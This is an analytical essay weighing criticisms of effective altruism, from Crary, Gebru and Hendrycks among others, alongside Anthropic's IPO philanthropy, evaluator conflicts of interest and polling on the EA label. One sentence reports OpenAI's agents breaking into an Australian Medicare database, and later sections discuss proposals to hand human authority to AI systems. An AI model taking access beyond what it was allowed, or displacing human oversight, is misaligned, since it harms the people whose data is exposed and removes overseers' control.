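On 8 October, Abi Olvera, a former diplomat, answered the attacks on effective altruism by listing its results. She credits the movement's charities with saving about 340,000 lives. She says its funders backed campaigns to build more housing before they were popular, helped ban pesticides commonly used in suicides, and paid for the final trial of a malaria vaccine. She admits that some EA research sounds odd, such as work on how much insects feel, but points out that universities also employ people to study very obscure subjects.

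On AI, her defence depends on separating most of the movement from its gloomiest members. She describes those who think AI is more than 50 percent likely to kill everyone as a loud minority, and suspects that many of them privately believe the risk is smaller but sound certain to spur people to act. This may reassure readers who find "doomers" alarming. It also protects the larger group's reputation at the expense of a smaller one within the movement, much as EA-adjacent people distance themselves from EA.

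Singer was more combative. He compared the lives saved by EA charities with the deaths that researchers attribute to the administration's cuts in foreign aid, and suggested that before the midterm elections the administration should spend less time attacking people and more supporting them. Readers who already disliked the administration probably enjoyed this. But critics were accusing EA of being a left-wing project, and the essay would have done little to persuade a Republican senator who was undecided about AI rules.

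### Defending the ideas or the name

Most of these arguments defend EA's ideas and history, and critics of the label can accept nearly all of them. An AI safety group can compare projects by cost-effectiveness, debate ethics, and disclose its donors without calling itself an EA group. Koehler herself says adding EA's qualities to the AI safety community would also be a reasonable strategy. If that worked, a separate AI safety field could keep the habits she values without the EA name.

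Supporters of the name reply that ideas survive because people teach them and meet to argue about them. Those people need to find one another, and "effective altruism" already has books, conferences and local groups attached to it. Reardon says that when he asks the people he most admires in this work how they got into it, they usually say they wanted to do good, read Singer or 80,000 Hours, and then spent a long time debating the ideas with others. Some of them might never have got involved under a vaguer name. Anyone who renamed the movement now would also have to explain why, which would bring up FTX again.

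The reply works well for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which would struggle to recruit people to a way of thinking it refused to name. It is much weaker for a laboratory that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The laboratory needs good engineers and the trust of both political parties, and its director can say, if asked, that she came to the subject through effective altruism.

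## The case that the problem is the substance and not the name

Other critics think effective altruism deserves much of its bad reputation because of how it reasons and who funds it, and a new name would change neither. They object to the way it measures good, its neglect of harms that AI already causes, its money from AI companies, and its supposed readiness to let machines make decisions.

### Counting good per dollar

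Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, argues in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) that the movement owes its success mainly to how well it fits the political and economic institutions behind some of the harms it treats. Donors who rank charities by good per dollar tend to favour work with countable results. The results of changing an institution arrive late and have many causes, so a campaign for a new law looks weak beside a shipment of bed nets. Money then goes to relieving harm rather than to changing the arrangements that produce it.

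Her main example is animal advocacy. EA brought the field a lot of money, and EA-guided groups that rate organisations became what she calls "king-makers". Organisations with poor ratings lost part of their funding, and others changed their missions to suit the metrics. She says many advocates kept their objections quiet for fear of alienating funders. Somebody could test this by comparing what the organisations did before and after the ratings began.

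Crary also has a deeper objection to EA, which grew out of consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. She thinks talk of doing the "most good" is confused. Suppose a mine poisons a village's water, and a donor could buy filters or pay for a lawsuit. The filters might prevent more illness per dollar, but the lawsuit could also establish that the company wronged the villagers. On a view like Crary's, there is no common scale for comparing that with preventing illness.

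The usual reply is that if changing institutions does more good, EA already recommends it. At the Congo grant's rate, $1 million of nets averts about 240 deaths. If the same money spent on reforming a health ministry had a 2 percent chance of averting 20,000 deaths, it would avert 400 in expectation, and an effective altruist should choose the reform. EA funders back some such work, including the campaigns for pesticide bans and for housing that Olvera lists. But if the true chance were 0.5 percent, the reform would avert only 100 deaths in expectation, and the nets would be the better choice. Nobody can reliably tell 2 percent from 0.5 percent in advance, so a donor who wants firm evidence will usually buy nets.

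The reply therefore works better for EA's principles than for its habits. Philosophers have kept arguing about it. *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (2019) rejects one version of the complaint that EA neglects large institutions, then proposes another. Effective altruists disagree about Crary's criticism. In *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, Crary (2020) urged an Oxford audience not to join the movement. A committed member who summarised the talk in *Alice Crary’s philosophical-institutional critique of EA* found it perhaps more compelling than any other broad criticism from outside. *Alice Crary's bad criticisms of effective altruism*, written after Crary debated Peter Singer, complains that she faults EA both for relying on trials and for backing long-term projects that nobody can test.

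Those two charges are compatible because EA demands trials for some causes and waives them for others, mainly AI safety. So the complaint about countable results fits malaria charities fairly well but hardly applies to AI safety. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) extends Crary's attack to longtermism, but Venkatesh Rao's version of the objection bears more directly on AI.

### Doubt about the model

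Rao is an essayist who has spent nearly 20 years on the edge of the rationalist community and has many friends in it. His "EA formation" also includes philanthropy, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. Rao thinks its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. An analyst might lower her probability of catastrophe from 80 percent to 60 percent and feel she has been humble enough. She is less likely to ask whether another moral tradition, or someone with practical experience, can see something her framework can't represent.

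This would be a minor fault in a school of philosophy, but it worries Rao because the network exists to redirect careers and money and now has considerable influence over how people think about AI. He doesn't think its aims are malign, but he wants other institutions to limit its power.

Open Philanthropy did pay people to question its assumptions. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes a team he came to lead, which investigated the beliefs behind the funder's priorities. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." This was a more serious effort than Rao's description suggests. But the first three hypotheses are predictions about AI, and the fourth is a judgment about the result. None of them is about whether a funder should rank problems on one scale at all, so the example partly supports Rao.

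His charge is also hard to disprove, because a critic can always say that someone's doubts don't go deep enough. Effective altruists do disagree about basic matters, including whether future people count as much as present ones. His criticism would be more useful if he named a decision that the network got wrong because its members couldn't recognize the limits of their own methods.

### Distant catastrophe and present harm

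Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI systems, published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) a month after FTX collapsed. She argues that the movement was driving the AI research agenda and starting a race to spread harmful systems, "ironically in the name of 'AI safety.'" Many effective altruists had concluded that the most pressing problem was a future machine that might exterminate humanity. 80,000 Hours put AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its career recommendations, and wealthy donors paid for the work.

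Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later placed EA in a group of seven movements they call TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, followers of the first four hope technology will let humans overcome their biological limits, merge with machines or spread through space. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven share members and ideas, have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and promise a utopia that makes building AGI seem worth almost any sacrifice.

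Torres, who used to work among people who study existential risk, recalls a colleague at a Cambridge research centre saying in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at the time but came to agree within months. The TESCREAL label describes a real social history, since many of the same people appear in several of the seven groups, but it is much less useful for predicting what anyone wants. It covers people who want AGI as soon as possible, people who want to ban it, and a retired teacher who gives 10 percent of her pension to malaria charities because she read Peter Singer.

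Gebru claims both that fear of distant catastrophe takes attention from present harms and that it speeds up AI. The first claim depends on whether attention and money are fixed. The Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch objects to how funders allocate resources, citing $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to alignment-focused AI safety research. But that money came from donors who chose the cause because they feared catastrophe, and they might never have spent it on fighting biased hiring software. Competition is more plausible where supply is limited, as with a legislative committee's hearings or a university's doctoral places.

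The distinction between present and future harm has also become less clear since 2022. When OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare database, the breach was both a privacy problem and a small case of lost control. People who care only about patients' records and people who fear human extinction could now support the same rule on testing AI agents.

The claim about speed has better evidence. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI money in 2017, and researchers who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic in 2021, which is now one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. Jacob Davis, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), adds that research on interpreting models and training them with human feedback has not solved alignment but has made AI perform better. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, also from the left, complains that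 companies such as Anthropic warn about dangers and then take in tens of billions of dollars.

Supporters answer that other companies would have built powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have cautious people among the leaders. This could be true, but it requires a comparison nobody can make with much confidence. Suppose Anthropic's competition brought dangerous AI forward by a year, and that an extra year of preparation would have cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points. To leave the world safer, the company would have to cut the risk by more than three points through its research or its influence on rivals. Even people who share its fears are unsure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observes that Anthropic makes very good models and that this is "not entirely a good thing".

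### From Anthropic's shares to its judges

The third argument is that people are slower to restrain a company if their grants, friends or next jobs depend on it. Williams applies this to effective altruism and Anthropic, arguing that the movement is too tied to the AI industry to stop it. Anthropic's founders and staff, many of whom have personal ties to the movement, are about to become some of the largest donors in history.

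Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, which would be worth $112 billion at that price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A month earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the pledges as expressions of intent, with no legal force. The founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients.

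Their pledges are one of several sources. The table converts the estimates that Canelakes reports to the closing price on 23 November, $87.64.

| Source | Approximate value | When money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Some after about six months, the rest within a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Company match for employees' gifts | $49 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts |
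| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |

The total is about $262 billion and will rise and fall with the share price. One percent of it would be $2.6 billion, more than the roughly $1.8 billion the listed AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

A small share of this money could reach the organisations that judge Anthropic, though most will probably go elsewhere. Singer told Pollard that it was a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. In a hypothetical case, an engineer who joined Anthropic early pledges $1 million in shares, and the company adds $3 million under its most generous match. She recommends that $1 million of the total go to a pooled fund for AI safety. The fund's managers then make a grant to a non-profit that tests AI models, and the non-profit later reviews a new version of Claude.

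Everyone in this chain can act properly, and the reviewers can still know that their donors' wealth depends on Anthropic. If a harsh review cut the share price by 10 percent, the charitable money in the table would shrink by about $26 billion.

Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. Its February 2026 safety policy recommends that independent bodies review the major companies' safety claims and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, saying Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers.

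Those organisations have different rules. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The written rule seems to permit a gift from the invented engineer, though METR says it is usually much stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no conflict-of-interest policies on gifts from these companies' employees.

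There is little sign yet that the money has made anyone less critical, partly because most of it can't be paid out until next year. Mowshowitz notes that in October METR publicly questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of EA, expects Anthropic's employees will mostly keep their promises, and would like them to spend the money improving their own industry, which they understand. He also thinks they will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless someone can hold the whole industry to account.

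Bias in which organisations get funded would be harder to detect. Karnofsky favours measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing down. A group that tests models fits that approach, but one that wants to halt AI development doesn't. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Her accusation doesn't prove that motive, since funders can turn a group down for many reasons. Still, if donors consistently preferred moderate groups, the field could become less willing to call for a halt even if each review were fair.

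Davis argues more broadly that EA has become a way for a small technology subculture to fund itself. By his count, nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risk, and about $150 million went to global health. Moore estimates that global health received about $350 million, or 35 percent of about $1 billion, so the size of the gap depends on whose count is used. Davis's word "increasingly" is also hard to reconcile with the large new commitments to global health that Coefficient Giving announced in July and November 2026.

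He is more convincing about the insularity. He notes that, despite an uproar, the EA fundraising body Manifund recently gave an administrative job to Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm and has a fraud conviction. But he also argues that AI safety can't be a neglected field when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, which confuses money for building AI with money for checking it.

In a companion article for Jacobin, *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), Davis examines the trust that will choose most of Anthropic's board. Its trustees include Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a prominent Washington think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Davis sees the appointments as a sign that EA and the security establishment are growing closer together, but they could also mean that Anthropic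 wanted people from outside EA to oversee it.

### Handing decisions to AI

EA usually judges an arrangement by its results. If an AI system would run a hospital, an economy or a country better than people do, someone who cares only about results has no obvious reason not to let it. Critics conclude that the movement undervalues self-government, including people's freedom to govern themselves badly.

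In November 2026 Axios reported that some people at Anthropic hold a view like this. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cites people familiar with internal discussions who said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also mentions an old product slide, made public through litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

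The article lists past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what the systems think makes sense to reward in humans. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. A company spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

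Amodei replied the same day that he did not want people to give up their free will to AI, and called the suggestion "absurd" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. He opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making different products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

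His distinction explains most of his earlier remarks, since driving and medicine are life-critical tasks. It explains the 2024 essay less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he had raised that economy only as a possibility, and said the AI systems' choices could derive from human values. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his denial did not address the earlier remarks.

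The Axios report is also thin evidence about effective altruism. It doesn't say how many employees hold the view or how many of them are effective altruists. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that belief in an eventual handover is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people "don't always think it's good." Someone who expects a handover may be working to prevent it, and many effective altruists entered the field because they feared that humans would lose control to AI.

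Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a more extreme charge in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. In an invented example of such reasoning, all future human happiness counts as 1 unit and the happiness of future AIs as 1,000, so losing every human would reduce the total by only about 0.1 percent.

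Very few people would accept that conclusion, and an effective altruist can reject it in several ways, such as holding that some acts are wrong however much total good they do, or doubting that AI systems will feel anything. Even someone who accepts the numbers has a strong reason to go slowly, because the loss from a 20-year delay is tiny compared with the loss from filling the universe with machines that turn out to feel nothing. Hendrycks's warning matters if a few powerful people at AI companies think otherwise, but outsiders would find that very hard to establish.

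Both sides can cite the programme MacAskill sets out for the movement in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. It includes work on AI welfare, which can sound like a first step towards giving AI systems power, but it also includes work on stopping small groups of humans from seizing power, which suggests a concern for self-government.

### Critics who want opposite things

These critics would not agree on how to reform effective altruism. Shyam Sankar, a technology executive writing from the right, says the movement wants to restrict Americans' access to AI and compares its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Forlini reports that the Trump administration has also attacked EA for promoting AI "doom". Williams thinks the movement cannot stop the AI industry. Gebru considers the focus on extinction a harmful distraction, while Hendrycks takes the risk of extinction seriously and fears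 that EA's philosophy increases it.

The critics also disagree about charity. In *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026), Pirate Wires complains that the movement asks Americans to care less about America, while Davis complains that too little of the money reaches distant strangers. If Coefficient Giving moved $300 million from AI safety to malaria nets in Nigeria, it would partly satisfy Davis but give Pirate Wires more to object to. Sankar might welcome the cut to AI safety, but anyone hoping to stop superintelligence would lose a funder.

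The critics disagree with each other, but some of their criticisms can still be right. They come closest to sharing a concern about Anthropic's new wealth. Pirate Wires expects AI companies' stock market listings to release well over $100 billion for philanthropy and worries about who will direct it. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objects that many of the company's new millionaires are effective altruists or at least "EA-curious". Organisations that review AI companies could answer part of this complaint by publishing their donors and refusing money from anyone who holds shares in a company they assess, including donations made through a pooled fund. They would have to decide soon, because many employees will be free to give their shares away in the spring.

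## What the public knows and thinks of effective altruism

In early 2025, only about 1 or 2 percent of US adults could explain what effective altruism was, although arguments about the EA label usually assume that people outside the movement have heard of it. The estimate comes from Pulse, a series of Rethink Priorities surveys of what Americans know and think about EA, cost-effective giving and related causes.

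### How many people have heard of it

Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025 for the second wave of Pulse. It weighted their answers to match the adult population on age, sex, income, race, education, region and party. Respondents picked the terms they had heard of from a list. About 12 percent of adults would pick "effective altruism" from such a list, but 8 percent would pick "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers made up. Many people apparently recognise the separate words and assume they have heard the phrase.

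Respondents who picked effective altruism were then asked whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and those who said yes had to explain it in their own words. An explanation met the "stringent" standard if it clearly mentioned a core idea, such as doing the most good through charity or careers, or a person or scandal connected with the movement. Vaguer answers could meet the "permissive" standard, and copied definitions met neither. Awareness was 1 to 2 percent by the permissive standard and just under 1 percent by the stringent one. At least five out of six people who claimed to know the term therefore failed to show that they did.

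The test may also miss people with a vague bad impression of effective altruism, which is what critics of the label worry about. Someone who vaguely remembers hearing something bad about it, but doesn't feel able to explain what it is, would count as unaware. The true share of people with some impression of EA is probably higher than 2 percent, though it can't be much higher than the 12 percent who claim to know the name.

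Polls without such checks report much higher familiarity. YouGov once reported that 22 percent of Americans were familiar with effective altruism and that 81 percent of those people approved of it. Taken literally, this means almost 18 percent of Americans knew about EA and liked it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* disputes this with a survey from October 2023, in which about 16 percent of respondents claimed to have heard of EA, but only 3 percent passed the first checks and about 1 percent passed the stricter ones.

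In the 2025 survey, American men were two to three times as likely as women to know about EA, and awareness was highest among people aged 25 to 45, people with high incomes and people with more education. Few Americans have heard of EA's organisations or leaders. Only 6 percent claimed to have heard of GiveWell and about 1 percent of 80,000 Hours, compared with 59 percent for the Gates Foundation. About as many people claimed to have heard of William MacAskill as of a made-up person.

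Even those low figures may be too high, because people can confuse organizations with similar names. The Humane League, an animal welfare charity, scored surprisingly well in the first wave of the survey, *Pulse 2024*. One reader wondered whether people were thinking of the band The Human League, but the researchers thought it more likely that they had confused the charity with the Humane Society.

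### What people think of it

Among people who knew about EA in 2025, 65 to 70 percent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 percent negatively, depending on how awareness was defined. These percentages are based on only about 56 to 112 people, or 1 to 2 percent of the 5,600 respondents. If 80 people answered and a quarter of them disliked EA, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way.

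*Wave 2 of Pulse*, by Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2025), found that people who had heard of FTX liked EA less than people who hadn't. Their average ratings of EA were 4.4 and 5.6 respectively by the stringent standard, and 4.5 and 5.5 by the permissive one. When a reader asked how many of EA's detractors knew about FTX, Elsey replied that most did, at least by the permissive standard. But he warned that telling EA's admirers about FTX wouldn't necessarily turn them against EA, because some of the detractors may have heard of EA only through the scandal.

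The first wave surveyed 4,890 adults between July and September 2024. *Pulse 2024* reports that nine people mentioned FTX when explaining what EA was, and all nine disliked EA. Mentioning the connection was enough to count as having heard of EA under the stringent standard, which helps explain why 38 percent of the people who met that standard were negative about EA, compared with 22 percent of those who met the permissive one. One reader took the difference to mean that people like EA less as they learn more about it. The researchers replied that the stringent standard measures how sure they are that someone has encountered EA, and that a person can meet the standard while getting most of the facts wrong.

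FTX can't have much affected EA's reputation among most of the public. In 2025, about 16 percent of adults claimed to have heard of FTX and 20 percent claimed to have heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, both down slightly from 2024. If those claims are accurate, at least seven out of eight people who knew about FTX could not have explained what effective altruism is.

At the end of the survey, Rethink Priorities gave everyone else a short description of EA. It described effective altruists as people who use evidence and careful thinking to work out how they can help most, for example by comparing charities' impact per dollar. It listed their main causes as global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. After reading this, 57 percent felt positive about EA, 36 percent neutral and 7 percent negative.

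Democrats liked the description more than Republicans did. Among Democrats, 67 percent were positive and 4 percent negative, compared with 50 percent and 10 percent among Republicans. This gap existed well before US officials began attacking EA in September 2026.

Opinion had become slightly less favourable since the first wave, when 64 percent were positive and 9 percent negative. Positive views fell from 73 to 67 percent among Democrats and from 59 to 50 percent among Republicans. Most of the shift was towards neutral answers, since the negative share did not rise overall.

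The description was friendly to EA. It didn't mention FTX, billionaires or shrimp, and it mentioned AI last, as one example of a long-term risk. Few people object to finding better ways of doing good. A description by one of EA's critics would surely have drawn more dislike, so the 7 percent is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how many people would dislike EA after hearing the arguments about it.

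### How many people knew about EA and disliked it

Multiplying the share of adults who know about EA by the share of those adults who dislike it gives a rough upper limit on the share who could have held EA against AI safety in 2025.

| Assumption | Know about EA | Of those, dislike it | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 2025 results | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| High end of the 2025 results | 2% | 28% | 0.6% |
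| Top of the 2023 range for awareness, with the highest dislike from 2024 | 4.4% | 38% | 1.7% |
| Everyone who claimed to know the term in 2025 | 12% | 28% | 3.4% |

The first two rows are the most realistic. A congressional district has roughly 600,000 adults, so between 1,200 and 3,400 would have known about EA and disliked it. More than twice as many would have known about it and liked it. Some of the people who disliked EA would have supported a particular AI safety law anyway, or opposed it for other reasons, so the label could have changed even fewer minds.

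These figures suggest that a legislator in 2025 had almost nothing to fear from voters who already disliked EA, and that an AI safety group had little to gain with the general public by dropping the label. But an opponent with an advertising budget can introduce voters to EA in unflattering terms, as coverage of Carrick Flynn's campaign did in Oregon. The figures don't measure how well that would work.

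Public concern about AI is also far too widespread to depend on EA's reputation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent held that view, at least 30 times the share who could explain EA the year before.

### Testing the names

Rethink Priorities has also run three pilot studies of how people react to EA's names and causes. These studies are the closest thing to direct evidence of how AI safety and EA compare in public opinion.

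In the first study, about 1,400 US adults rated how much they liked eight causes, which were described without being named. Each person read either a moderate or a more controversial description of each cause, chosen at random. For AI, the moderate version was about making advanced systems safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one mentioned human extinction. The controversial versions were generally less liked, but the difference was large for factory farming and digital minds and close to zero for pandemics and climate change.

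Digital minds and the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp did poorly in both versions, although they also drew the most neutral answers. This gives some support to people who worry about AI safety's association with EA's stranger causes. The study also found that Democrats liked every cause more than Republicans did, so the party gap over EA may have little to do with EA itself. Republicans are also less worried about AI, with 29 percent calling its risks very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), compared with 53 percent of Democrats.

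The second study divided about 2,100 US adults into three groups. One group saw only names, such as "effective altruism" and "longtermism", another saw only descriptions, and the third saw both. Most names did worse alone than with a description, mainly because more people were neutral about them, but people liked "effective giving" about as much without a description. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, and people chose it most often as the item they liked least.

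These results suggest that "effective altruism" puzzles people more than it offends them. But the study described EA as a movement that researches charities and careers, and did not mention AI, so it could not show whether people would think less of an AI safety proposal if they knew it came from effective altruists.

The third study, of about 1,200 UK adults, did include AI safety. Everyone saw names with descriptions and rated them from 1 to 7.

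| Item | Average rating | Chance that a person rates AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | n/a |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Effective altruism | Close to effective giving | n/a |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

In the last column, 50 percent means no difference. AI safety beat effective giving and effective altruism by a modest margin and longtermism by a large one. People were also more interested in learning about AI safety than about longtermism, which again came last.

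Although AI safety was more popular than EA, the study doesn't show that AI safety should drop EA, because it never presented the two together. A person might like vaccines more than the World Health Organization and still trust a vaccine more after learning that the organisation recommends it. The results are better evidence against using longtermism to explain why AI safety matters, since people could support the cause without hearing about the distant future.

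The researchers also warned that each person had rated multiple items. This helps a small study detect differences, but it encourages people to compare the items with one another. Someone who has just given AI safety a 6 may give longtermism a 4 to show that she prefers AI safety, though she might have given longtermism a 5 on its own. In real life, people usually encounter one name at a time. The researchers advised readers not to change their minds much until larger studies had replicated the results.

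### A pollster from inside the movement

Rethink Priorities has close ties to EA. It runs the EA Survey, posts its findings on the EA Forum, and advises funders and organisations that work on EA's main causes. In its 2025 results, it also identified groups the movement might do more to reach, such as women and Black and Hispanic Americans, who liked the description of EA more than average but were less likely to know about the movement.

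These ties are a reason for some caution, but the main findings don't look biased in EA's favor. The group found that almost nobody had heard of the movement, and it disputed a YouGov poll that made EA look both famous and popular. The ties matter more for choices such as how to describe EA and which explanations to accept. An independent pollster could repeat the survey with two descriptions of EA, one by a supporter and one by a critic, and compare the answers.

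### Whether the figures are out of date

The second wave seems to be Rethink Priorities' latest published data on attitudes to EA, and its interviews ended about 17 months before the attacks of September 2026. The awareness figures are probably too low now, because senior officials and national news organisations spent weeks talking about EA after the attacks began. At the start of the attacks, the headline on Scribner's article still described EA as an "obscure philosophy".

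Singer wrote in October 2026 that most people familiar with EA's principles support it, and linked to an article in The Economist. He gave no figures or survey date, and his claim would also fit the 2025 results, so it is weak evidence that EA remained popular after the attacks.

FTX offers some reason to doubt that awareness of EA has soared. The exchange's collapse was in the news for months, yet the share of Americans who could explain EA was about the same in October 2023 as before the scandal. But most FTX coverage was about missing money, with EA as a detail of Bankman-Fried's biography. In 2026 EA itself was the target, so people had more reason to remember the name.

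A small rise in awareness could still greatly increase the number of people who dislike EA. As an invented example, suppose 1.5 percent of adults knew about EA before the attacks and a quarter of them disliked it, which is about 0.4 percent of all adults. If awareness then rose to 10 percent, and half of the newly aware disliked EA because they had first heard of it from its critics, about 4.6 percent of adults would dislike it. That would be roughly 12 times as many people, though still fewer than one adult in 20. Getting real figures would require a new survey with the same checks.

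### Officials, journalists and engineers

The average American's opinion of EA may matter much less than the opinions of a few thousand people who make decisions about AI, and who are far more likely to have heard of it. *Pulse 2024* expected much higher awareness among young people in Silicon Valley, and the same team's research at elite US universities suggested that average awareness there could be over 10 percent. Congressional offices, newspapers and AI companies all recruit from those universities.

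If a committee of 25 legislators were like the general public in 2025, probably none of them would both know about EA and dislike it. If half of them knew about it and a quarter of those disliked it, about three would. An AI safety bill that would have passed the committee 14 to 11 would fail 11 to 14 if those three switched from yes to no because of its EA supporters.

A journalist's opinion of EA can also affect people who have never heard of it. If she thinks effective altruists are a cult, she may quote someone else about AI risk, and her readers won't know why. An engineer's opinion directly affects only their own career, but some safety teams have so few suitable candidates that losing one matters.

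When a reader of *Pulse 2024* asked why the public's opinion was worth measuring, the researchers replied that politicians who support EA's aims may find it hard to act against broad public opposition, and that public attitudes also influence what people in powerful jobs think. They added that some effective altruists want ordinary people to join the movement. The researchers agreed that surveying people in technology and policy would be valuable, but said such surveys would need separate funding and samples.

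### The missing experiment

None of these surveys tested whether people think less of an AI safety message when it comes from effective altruists, but a fairly simple experiment could. Researchers would write a short proposal, for example that AI companies must report serious accidents to the government within three days. Randomly assigned groups would then read the same proposal with different information about who was behind it.

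| Group | Who is behind the proposal |
|---|---|
| 1 | No information |
| 2 | A non-profit research group |
| 3 | An effective altruism research group |
| 4 | The same EA group, with a supporter's description of EA |
| 5 | The same EA group, with a critic's description that mentions FTX |
| 6 | The non-profit from group 2, with an equally harsh criticism of its donors |

Afterwards, everyone would say whether they supported the rule and how much they trusted the people proposing it. Each person would see only one version, which avoids the problem with the pilot studies.

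The difference between groups 2 and 3 would show the effect of the name alone. Group 5 would show what happens when opponents explain the name, and group 6 would show whether they could do as much damage without it. If support fell equally in groups 5 and 6, that would strongly support the claim that critics would successfully attack any label. If it fell much further in group 5, the EA label would be a handicap.

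If 60 percent of people normally support the rule, the experiment would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of five percentage points. Six groups would need 9,000 people, well over the 5,600 in the second wave of Pulse. Detecting a two-point drop would take about 9,500 people per group.

Most members of the public would also be hearing of EA for the first time, so researchers would have to repeat the test with congressional staff, journalists and engineers. Such people are hard to recruit, and with 150 staffers in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only drops of about 16 points or more. Researchers could collect more data from each staffer by showing her several proposals with randomly chosen sponsors, but she might then notice that the sponsors vary and start comparing them.

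Researchers could add two groups to test the claim that hiding a link to EA damages trust more than admitting it. Both would read the proposal with no mention of EA. One group would then read a statement from the organisation disclosing its EA funding, and the other a news story exposing it. If the second group trusted the organisation less, the organisation would have done better to disclose the funding first.

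## What happened when the US administration attacked effective altruism

In September 2026 senior US officials began attacking effective altruism by name, days after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development. Few of the officials' arguments were new. Opponents of AI regulation had been attacking the movement since at least 2023.

### Earlier attacks

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It quoted critics who feared that the fellows would push lawmakers to focus on speculative catastrophes and to favour licensing rules that suited the biggest AI companies. Outside groups have long funded fellows in Congress, and two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft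 and other technology companies were also supporting some of the AI fellows there. But critics of AI safety could now correctly say that EA money had paid for people who advised Congress on AI.

In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 used the funding argument against the bill. They brought up Sam Bankman-Fried and pointed out that the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy.

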